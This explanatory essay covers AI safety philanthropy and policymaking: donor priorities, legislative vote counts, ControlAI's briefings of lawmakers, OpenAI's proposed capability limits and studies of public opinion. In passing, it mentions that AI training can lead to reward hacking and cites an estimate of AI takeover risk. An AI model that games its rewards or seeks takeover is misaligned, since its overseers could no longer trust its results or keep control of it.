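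Some donors try to avoid financial conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it does not profit from the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation cannot separate its finances from the AI industry while its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares.

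The best defense of concentrated funding is that it came early. In 2015, most experts had hardly considered whether AI could cause human extinction, so a government agency would have had trouble justifying research on it. A few donors could fund the research anyway, and if they were wrong, they would have wasted mainly their own money.

### Research and advocacy

Some advocates think donors have also been too cautious in paying for research on AI policy while neglecting the people who would take the results to politicians. They often cite a figure of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. The head of a Washington advocacy group calculated it in 2025 from job titles on organizations' websites and LinkedIn, which gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The count excluded technical safety researchers, government employees and most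 professors.

Most of the field's institutional donors had turned this group down, so its head was not a neutral observer. The count also left out the group's own ten staff, and including them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Many researchers also talk to officials some of the time, and a rough allowance for this lowers the original ratio to just under 3. The ratio therefore depends on how the groups are defined, but no reasonable adjustment makes them equal in size.

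The argument for hiring more advocates is that policy research achieves little until someone uses it. If about 56 advocates already have more good proposals than they can explain to Congress, another report will probably go unread. Synthetic DNA screening, for example, has been proposed but is still not mandatory in the United States.

Researchers answer that advocates need something workable to ask for. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing that AI governance needs more technical research and talent, warns that badly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval before sale could fail to make AI safer. Such rules could also burden researchers and protect large companies from smaller competitors. A law requiring companies to prove that a model is safe would achieve little if nobody knew how to test its safety. The carpenter comparison fits research that only produces more proposals,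 but it fits poorly when the research produces the test that an inspector will use.

The staffing ratio also does not show that donors prefer research. Fewer advocates than researchers may have applied for funding, and American law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. Showing a preference would require acceptance rates for comparable research and advocacy proposals.

Donors' statements and grants are better evidence. Open Philanthropy worried as early as 2015 that attention to AI risk might lead to harmful regulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it does not want to fund work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The large 2026 grants Coefficient has highlighted include the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for the technical lab Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. All three mainly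 do research.

Other donors are more willing to fund advocacy. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute pays video makers and other creators to warn the public. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only about a twelfth as much as Coefficient in 2025. The complaint that research is easier to fund than advocacy is probably right, though the ratio of 3.6 is weak evidence for it.

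It would take about 147 more advocates to match the number of American governance researchers. Assuming each costs $250,000 a year, the total would be about $37 million a year, or less than 4% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. A handful of people at Coefficient could decide to fund them, within the legal limits on lobbying.

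## How many lawmakers, officials and company heads decide policy

A donor can fund research without anyone else's permission, but an American law on AI needs the consent of several hundred people, some of whom can block it alone. Voluntary rules need agreement only from the heads of the companies that adopt them, who can drop the rules just as easily.

### The formal count

If every seat is filled and everyone votes, an ordinary federal law needs 218 of the 435 representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the president, or 279 people in all. A simple majority of senators can pass a bill, but opponents can prevent a final vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, which is 79 more votes than it needs when the president signs the bill.

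| Decision | Legislators needed | Executive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | 218 representatives, 60 senators | President | 279 |
| Federal law over a veto | 290 representatives, 67 senators | None | 357 |
| Executive order | None | President | 1 |
| California law | 41 Assembly members, 21 senators | Governor | 63 |
| California law over a veto | 54 Assembly members, 27 senators | None | 81 |
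| New York law | 76 Assembly members, 32 senators | Governor | 109 |

Blocking a federal bill takes far fewer people than passing one. Forty-one senators can do it by refusing to end debate. Most bills die earlier, because a committee chair never schedules a vote on them or the Speaker of the House or Senate majority leader keeps them off the floor. A majority of representatives can sign a petition to force a vote, but this rarely works. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026. The bill had an unusual advantage because two of them, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, could have stopped such a bill but were helping to write it.

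Suppose a bill needs the approval of five people or bodies, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Making one of them certain to agree raises that only to 24%. If instead four are 90% likely to agree and the fifth only 5%, the bill's chance is about 3%. Making the first four certain to agree would raise it only to 5%, so advocates would do much better to work on the fifth.

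Politicians don't decide independently. A president who wants a bill can bring along the Speaker, several committee chairs and most of the party, so instead of 279 people, it may be enough to persuade a few leaders and a few dozen members whose votes are uncertain. A bill is therefore easier to pass if the leaders like it and nearly hopeless if they don't.

The president can sign an executive order alone, without Congress, but the order can only direct the government to use powers and money it already has. The next president can cancel it just as easily. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months.

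In Britain, advocates who persuade the prime minister and the relevant ministers to back a bill can expect several hundred votes to follow if the government has a solid majority. The House of Commons has 650 members of parliament (MPs), but such a government controls most of the timetable, and its MPs usually vote as their leaders ask. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them. Without the government's support, advocates need an ordinary MP to introduce a bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

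### Two governors and three AI bills

California's SB 1047 passed the state Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024, with more votes than it needed in both. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties.

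Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The bill had the support of 78 legislators, which was enough for an override in the Senate but six votes short in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, and it did not override this veto.

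Advocates disagree about what would have changed one governor's mind on the bill, and both sides are guessing. Some think the bill should have addressed extinction more openly, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. Others think a stronger bill would only have been easier to attack.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature then passed SB 53, a milder bill that drew on their report. He signed it a year after the veto. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York got a milder law without a veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to cut the fines and bring the text closer to California's law.

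| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $1 million |
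| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under either of the other laws. A governor who can veto a bill can also bargain over its contents, and in both states the result was a weaker law that passed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't overturn those laws itself, but a judge or an act of Congress could.

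### The people behind the votes

Counts of formal decision-makers leave out the people who advise a governor or minister on a bill. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA estimates that the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people worldwide decide how much political will there is to reduce AI risk. He argues against trying to persuade only President Trump, because advocates can't reach him directly and a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, which depend on the media and the people around them. A law also needs an adviser to draft it and a minister to give it priority.

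Congress and the House of Commons together have 1,185 members, more than the top of the estimated range, so the estimate makes sense only if most legislators follow somebody else's lead. The number needed also depends on what advocates want. A California law needed perhaps a dozen persuaded people, including a committed sponsor and the governor, while a treaty would need such people in every important country.

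Most of these people hear about AI mainly from the industry. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes a count showing that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024. That is more than five for each of the roughly 56 advocates working on American AI governance, although many of these lobbyists deal with taxes, privacy or other subjects.

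CeSIA's four levels of belief run from Level 0, knowing that serious people see a big problem, to Level 3, pushing for safety at some personal cost or alone. At least a third of the policymakers the head of CeSIA has met at international forums had not reached even Level 0. He accepted a reader's proposal for an eight-step ladder, which separates people who agree privately from those who have said so on the record. Its top step is a champion who recruits other politicians. The extra steps are useful because an adviser who agrees in private may be easy to miss, and a public supporter may never do anything more.

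### From discussing to supporting

The post reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of control by July 2026, and that the number was doubling roughly every 5.5 months. If that continued, the number t months after July 2026 would be

40 × 2^(t/5.5)

Going from 40 members of Congress discussing the subject to half of Congress, or 268, would take about 2.7 doublings, or 15 months, which would be October 2027. By the same formula, all 535 members would be discussing it by the spring of 2028, and the count would then exceed 535, so the growth must slow at some point.

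Growth may already have been slower than the post suggests. The post says that only "a handful" of members had discussed these subjects in early 2023. If the number had doubled every 5.5 months since then, it would have grown about 175-fold, and the starting number would have been a quarter of one member. If "a handful" means five, reaching 40 took only three doublings, or one every 14 months. At that rate, half of Congress would be discussing AGI or loss of control in about three years, in the second half of 2029. Growth may have sped up recently, but the 15-month projection is not reliable enough to plan around.

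Politicians can also discuss the danger publicly without committing to vote for a bill. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that at a meeting in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction." Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at another hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

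Some members of Congress take AGI seriously but might well vote against slowing American companies down, because they fear losing a race to China. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to look up every member's public statements and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial on AI for 151 members. The paper identified 21 who took AGI seriously, seven of whom were worried only or mainly about China winning the race. The scores are noisy, and the list is about half as long as CeSIA's, perhaps partly because it is older and uses a stricter standard.

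A reader who works in policy warned, about both counts, that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the ones closest to special interests. A lawmaker can say that AI is alarming and then find a flaw in every bill to address it. Since every bill has flaws, this is hard to tell apart from honest disagreement.

The three members CeSIA puts at Level 3 have all championed specific measures. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to have advanced systems tested for loss of control before release, even though the Republican administration was pushing in the opposite direction. Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently, which made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).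 If the ratio stayed at three champions to 40 members discussing the subject, Congress would have about 20 champions once half its members were discussing it, enough to sponsor bills and fill hearings. Even if all 20 were senators, they would need 40 more votes to end debate, but those votes could come from senators who were not champions.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI has tried to win supporters in private meetings, where its staff explain to a lawmaker why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement. The British version cites the extinction warning by scientists and company heads, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed this version to MPs and their staff,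 they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

By May 5, 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, after more than 160 meetings. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a comparison by members of a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 7% of MPs had signed, roughly the same as the share of Congress that had discussed AGI or loss of control, but signing a statement is a stronger commitment than asking a question at a hearing.

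Dividing supporters by lawmakers briefed overstates how persuasive the meetings were, because some people signed after an email or before their meeting had started. ControlAI's earlier figures gave a rate of about three in four by that method. Among those who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. This is still a very high rate for a campaign that began with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people doing the briefings.

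lgonza compared the campaign with eight others. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, slightly more than the 87 MPs who backed a referendum on EU membership in the first year of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. But Zero Hour has 246 supporters at Westminster, more than twice as many as ControlAI, and it isn't among the campaigns that lgonza credits with winning legislation. The Big Ask, which led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, had 412 MPs on a parliamentary motion and about 200,000 people writing letters.

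García Martínez describes a pattern like Granovetter's thresholds. The first supporter was the hardest to get. Growth was steady from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, and then recruiting became easier because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs felt safer once people they trusted had signed. But growth later slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after about a year, and had 125 five months later, so the average fell from about eight a month to five. By then ControlAI had started to ask lawmakers for more than a signature, which may explain some of the slowdown.

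The supporters started to act. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one about an international moratorium. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence in Britain.

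More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban and seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from Wales, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, set for November 19 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Burnham has said that Britain is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, but that falls well short of supporting a ban.

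This is roughly what one would expect from the formal count under British rules. Backbench MPs and peers can get a subject debated, but they can't pass a law without the government's help. Their signatures are useful mainly if they make ministers more willing to act, or if a signatory later becomes a minister.

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, along with more than 90 congressional offices in Washington (Andrea 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). Ishual, an employee in Canada, has personally briefed more than 135 of about 430 federal lawmakers since July 2025 (Ishual 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign, and Parliament has held hearings on superintelligence. One person reached almost a third of a national legislature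 in less than a year and a half, so few advocates are needed to start these conversations.

### What one conversation can change

ControlAI's results look surprising given research on door-to-door canvassing. The head of CeSIA cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 53rd. These conversations were unusually careful, and ordinary campaign contact has almost no effect on how people vote.

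If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations can move at most about 3% of people from refusing to sign a statement to agreeing. Nearly half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed signed. Either the briefings changed minds far more than canvassing does, or many of the lawmakers were already willing to sign and nobody had asked them.

The briefings may have persuaded lawmakers to sign, or the lawmakers who signed may already have agreed. Broockman and Kalla studied voters, who often have settled views on the subjects that canvassers raise. Many of the lawmakers had never thought about superintelligence, and their briefings lasted longer than ten minutes. Politicians also meet campaigners and sign things as part of their job. But lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably sympathetic already, and some signed without one. Sending the statement to one randomly chosen group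 of lawmakers and briefing another would show how much the briefings matter, but ControlAI's figures don't include such a test.

The head of CeSIA concludes from the canvassing research that a single 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent people. He therefore wants funders to stop treating a second group with the same message as a waste of money. The research is weak evidence for this because it tested single conversations with voters, not repeated ones. He is still likely to be right about harder commitments, such as defending a bill for months against officials, colleagues and companies.

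Lawmakers also need to know what action they can take. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what a lawmaker could do about the problem, pointing out that someone could go home very aware of it and still not know. ControlAI now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

### Company heads

The heads of a few AI companies can change policy without a vote. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

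Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

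A model that gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic replied four days later. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company that had reached the limit on text prediction could keep making its model better at writing software or running experiments, and its perplexity might hardly change. Reward hacking also arises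 in this kind of training, so the limit could encourage a method that safety researchers already worry about.

A few people at two competing companies went from a proposal to published data and technical objections in less than a week, while SB 53 took a year and required a governor to change his mind. But they have agreed only to keep talking, and Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the leading Chinese developers, which also build advanced models, would have to agree too. Unlike a law, which binds even its opponents, a voluntary limit leaves any company free to refuse it and take customers from those that accept. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products, so American officials would probably need a say as well.

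Company heads may matter even more for their influence on governments. They can usually get a meeting with a president or prime minister, which most advocates can't. A company that has accepted a limit has reason to want a law that imposes the same limit on its competitors. Legislators might still distrust a rule that the largest companies helped to write, especially if small rivals would find it harder to meet.

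### Whether early rules do more harm than good

More political will doesn't help if it produces bad rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that rushing to act would lock in bad rules. He thinks light regulation is safer because he considers the American government incompetent and self-serving, and he would want much stronger evidence of danger before it intervened.

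The head of CeSIA replies that the disagreement comes down mostly to how likely a catastrophe is. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues with roughly today's effort. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, Greenblatt first estimated 7% and now says about 19%, so the agreement and slowdown would remove 26 percentage points of risk. Someone who starts from a 1% risk and expects the same proportional reduction would gain only about 0.6 points. If bad rules did as much harm as a 5-point rise in the risk, accepting them would be worthwhile on Greenblatt's figures but not for someone who starts from 1%.

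Bad rules could also make a catastrophe more likely, so Ball's objection doesn't depend only on a low estimate of the risk. Such rules might weaken the most careful developers or give a government control over systems that it would misuse. Someone who fears a takeover has at least as much reason to worry about this. The reply to Ball is stronger for modest measures such as incident reporting, which would help people find out whether current safety methods are failing and would be fairly easy to repeal.

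The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 is already becoming outdated. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however capable a model below that threshold may be. Kaplan disclosed in the reply to OpenAI that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than that. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, starting in 2027, but changing the definition will still take 41 Assembly members, 21 senators and the governor.

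## When majority opinion changes policy

Large majorities in polls often support laws that never pass. Besides public opinion, legislators consider their own beliefs, their party and the groups that pay for campaigns. Political scientists have tried to separate these influences by comparing what the public wanted with what governments later did.

### What happened to 1,779 proposals

The best-known comparison of public opinion with policy is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in American federal policy. They then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether the change had happened within four years of the survey.

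The surveys recorded income, so Gilens could estimate support at different income levels. The 50th percentile represented average citizens, and the 90th, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, represented the affluent. Few people would call that rich, but Gilens and Page argued that the truly wealthy differ from average citizens in similar ways and to a greater degree.

For interest groups, they began with *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded which side each took. Let F be the number of groups strongly in favor of a proposal plus half the number somewhat in favor, and let O be the same count for opponents. The interest-group score is

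ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra group add less to the score than the one before. A second supporting group adds 0.41, but an eleventh adds only 0.09.

Gilens and Page then estimated how the chance of adoption changed when one set of views changed and the other two stayed neutral.

| Whose views change | Chance of adoption at low support | Chance of adoption at high support |
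|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens (20% or 80% in favor) | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups (five strongly opposed and none in favor, or strongly favorable) | 16% | 47% |

On these estimates, the support of average citizens made almost no difference. They still got many of the policies they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted the same ones. Some newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page hadn't called it one.

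Policy change was difficult regardless of who wanted it. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups passed only about 56% of the time. When a narrow majority of the public favored a change, it happened about 30% of the time, rising to about 43% when 80% favored it. Interest groups tended to oppose change. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed 55% and favored 36%.

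Business groups had more total influence than membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue. The average business group and the average membership group were about equally influential. Advocates who face an industry lobby may therefore gain influence by adding organizations to their side.

### Whether the affluent usually win

Bashir (2015) objected that Gilens and Page's study could not show whose views the government was following. Across the 1,779 proposals, the views of average and affluent citizens correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that affected both groups' survey answers. The study gave affluent citizens an influence score of 0.76 and average citizens 0.03. Bashir created artificial data in which the true score for average citizens was about 0.4, then applied the same method.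 The method wrongly put their influence near zero in more than 20% of trials.

Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was faulty. Bashir had kept only about 5% of the artificial datasets, unusual ones in which average citizens appeared to have little influence. The way Bashir turned the results into yes-or-no outcomes had also shrunk the scores. When Gilens reran the simulation without those two steps, fewer than 1% of trials gave a score near zero. Gilens's argument is the stronger one, since correlated views make estimates less precise but do not push one group's score toward zero.

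Bashir's other objections are harder to answer. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in whether proposals passed. When neither average nor affluent citizens favored a change, it still happened 23% of the time, so much of what decides policy is missing from the model. Gilens and Page also wrote that average citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with the affluent or with organized interests. Bashir found that average citizens got their way on 47% of the 185 proposals where most of them disagreed with most of the affluent.

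*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same 185 disagreements in more detail, calling the affluent group "the rich". Majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on the other 1,594 proposals, or 89.6% of the total. When they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each group won mostly by blocking what the other wanted. Among disagreements of at least 10 percentage points, the rich won 56 out of 101.

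| Majorities in favor | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None of the poor, the middle or the rich | 546 | 24% |
| The middle but not the rich | 78 | 26% |
| The rich but not the middle | 107 | 37% |
| The poor, the middle and the rich | 881 | 40% |

The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies passed, although 185 cases are too few to be sure how much better. Their wins did not always move policy to the right. For example, the abortion pill RU-486 became available with majority support from the rich and against the wishes of the middle class.

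Gilens and Page could still be right that the affluent have more influence, because their study took into account the size of each majority, while Branham and colleagues counted only which majority won. When majorities of both groups favored a proposal, it passed 44% of the time if support was higher among the rich and 35% of the time if it was higher among the middle class. The statistical advantage of the affluent comes mostly from cases like these.

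For someone with a popular proposal, the last row of the table matters more than the dispute about income. It covers 881 changes that majorities in every income group wanted, 60% of which did not happen. In an account by the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, Page argues that this is especially serious when many people think policy needs to change.

Senators may respond more to their constituents' party than to their income. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 in *The Party or the Purse?* (2019). They concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly by neglecting senators' tendency to favor their own party's supporters.

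### How often states follow the majority

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state, on subjects from abortion to education. State policy matched majority opinion only half the time, but a state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose every state adopts a policy as soon as 65% of its residents support it, and not before. Policy then follows opinion closely, but any state with support between 50% and 65% lacks a policy that most of its residents want. Advocates would not change a state's policy by raising support from 45% to 60%, but they would by raising it from 60% to 66%.

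Lax and Phillips also found that states were more likely to follow the majority on salient issues. A later study of seven health and immigration policies, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found that states were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was lopsided.

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein's review of research from leading journals, also found that public opinion affects policy more on issues people care about. Opinion had a detectable effect in about three-quarters of the estimates, and the effect generally remained after researchers allowed for the influence of interest groups and elites. Burstein warned that these results might not apply to all issues. Pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so researchers know least about the issues that get little attention.

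Individual legislators follow their voters more often than chance would predict. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Citizens had challenged all 33 laws by petition, so the figure for ordinary laws is probably higher.

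Legislators seemed to follow their own convictions more than their voters' opinions. They voted with their district 93% of the time when its opinion on a law fitted their ideology, but 28% of the time when the two conflicted. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing a form of aerial wolf hunting that the state's voters had banned less than four years earlier. The ban had left little doubt about what voters thought, and they repealed the new law.

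Fear of losing an election made little difference. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to follow their voters than those in safe ones, and legislators in their last permitted term followed theirs about as often as everyone else. The share of votes that matched district opinion was 17 percentage points higher for laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than for laws the paper ignored. But when Matsusaka compared the same legislators' votes on different laws, the gap shrank to under five points and could have been due to chance. This is weaker evidence that salience matters than Burstein's review gives.

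Public opinion still changed some votes. If support in the district rose from 40% to 60%, an ideologically opposed legislator's chance of voting for a law rose from about 20% to 50%. A campaign that persuades voters can therefore win over some opposed legislators, but replacing one at the next election would usually have a larger effect on the vote.

### Why a small group can beat a large majority

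A politician can safely ignore a majority unless some of its members would vote, donate or campaign because of that one issue.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in an election, and 90% of them support a bill. Only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, but 15% of the opponents would.

| | Voters | Would change their vote | Votes at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 270,000 | 1% | 2,700 |
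| Opponents | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |

The politician would lose 1,800 more votes by backing this bill than by opposing it, although nine in ten voters want it. Advocates could reverse this without changing anyone's opinion of the bill if just over 1,800 more of its supporters, or 0.6% of all voters, cared enough to base their vote on it. Persuading the 30,000 opponents to support the bill would be a much larger job. Persuading them only to stop basing their vote on it, even if they still disliked it, would work just as well as winning their support.

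Politicians also have to guess these numbers. The people who call or write to them influence the guess, and politicians can easily overlook those who don't. Matsusaka cites research showing that legislators sometimes misjudge what their constituents want, and that some change their votes after seeing better evidence.

### Background checks for gun buyers

In 2013 American law required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer had a disqualifying criminal record. That April, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported checks on all buyers.

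The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal failed because it needed 60 votes. The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported it but voted no so that he could bring it back later, which means it was five supporters short, not six.

Opponents of gun control were much more likely than supporters to act on their views. In January 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect gun rights. Gun control led by 51% to 45%. But 23% of those who put gun rights first had given money to an organization with a position on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. Donors who favored gun rights therefore made up about 10% of all adults, and donors who favored gun control under 3%, a ratio of about four to one.

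Senators heard from the two sides in similarly uneven numbers. In a poll, 94% of North Dakota respondents supported background checks. Heidi Heitkamp, one of the state's senators, voted no and explained that she had "heard overwhelmingly from the people of North Dakota." The poll and her account can both be accurate, because people who contact a senator about guns are a small and unusual part of the population.

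Intensity was only part of the explanation. Many senators who voted no were conservatives who probably disliked the bill anyway, as Matsusaka's findings would suggest. Public support was also weaker than it had appeared in polls. Just after the vote, Pew found that 47% of Americans were angry or disappointed about the result, while 39% were relieved or happy. In 2016, Nevada voters approved background checks for private sales by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected them.

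"Background checks" sounds reasonable to almost everyone, but a ballot measure has details, and opponents have months to criticize them during a campaign. A poll question about making AI companies test their products for safety also leaves out the details that opponents would criticize. If support starts at 75%, compared with 90% for the gun campaign, it may be considerably lower once people have heard the other side's advertisements.

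### Quiet politics

Opponents of gun control had millions of committed voters, but an industry with few such voters can still win if hardly anyone is paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how European countries and Japan set the rules for corporate takeovers. These rules determine who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters take an interest in them. Culpepper found that the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

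Managers could influence policy without bribing anyone or threatening to leave the country, because they knew far more about the subject than legislators did. Legislators had little reason to spend months learning about something that would win them no votes. Governments put business representatives on the committees that drafted the rules, and journalists relied on the same people to explain those rules. Where these representatives were the only experts involved, their companies had a large advantage even if everyone acted honestly.

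On executive pay, by contrast, newspapers reported on huge bonuses, voters were angry, and politicians could gain by taking on the managers. More attention gives legislators a reason to find independent experts and to worry about appearing to favor a company. Business can still win on a high-profile issue, but it has to persuade people in public, where its opponents can answer.

Much AI regulation fits this description. A law's effect can depend on which models it covers, how soon a company must report an incident and who inspects the safety tests. The companies that train the models know most about all three. New York's governor, for example, negotiated smaller fines in the RAISE Act after legislators had passed it, and few voters follow negotiations at that stage. When few voters are paying attention, hardly anyone outside the negotiations is in a position to object, though this does not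 prove that companies got their way on any particular clause.

An advocate can also use quiet politics. Incident reporting may be easier to get through a committee if it hasn't become a partisan fight. Quiet politics works best for measures companies can tolerate, and poorly for any that would stop them from training their next model.

### When change becomes possible

Salience rises and falls, so the timing of a proposal matters. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some subjects suddenly reach the top of the government's agenda. He drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transportation policy in the late 1970s.

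Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. People notice problems, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop proposals, which may take years and are not necessarily a response to the latest problem. Politics changes through elections, shifts in the national mood and new officials. A policy window opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide.

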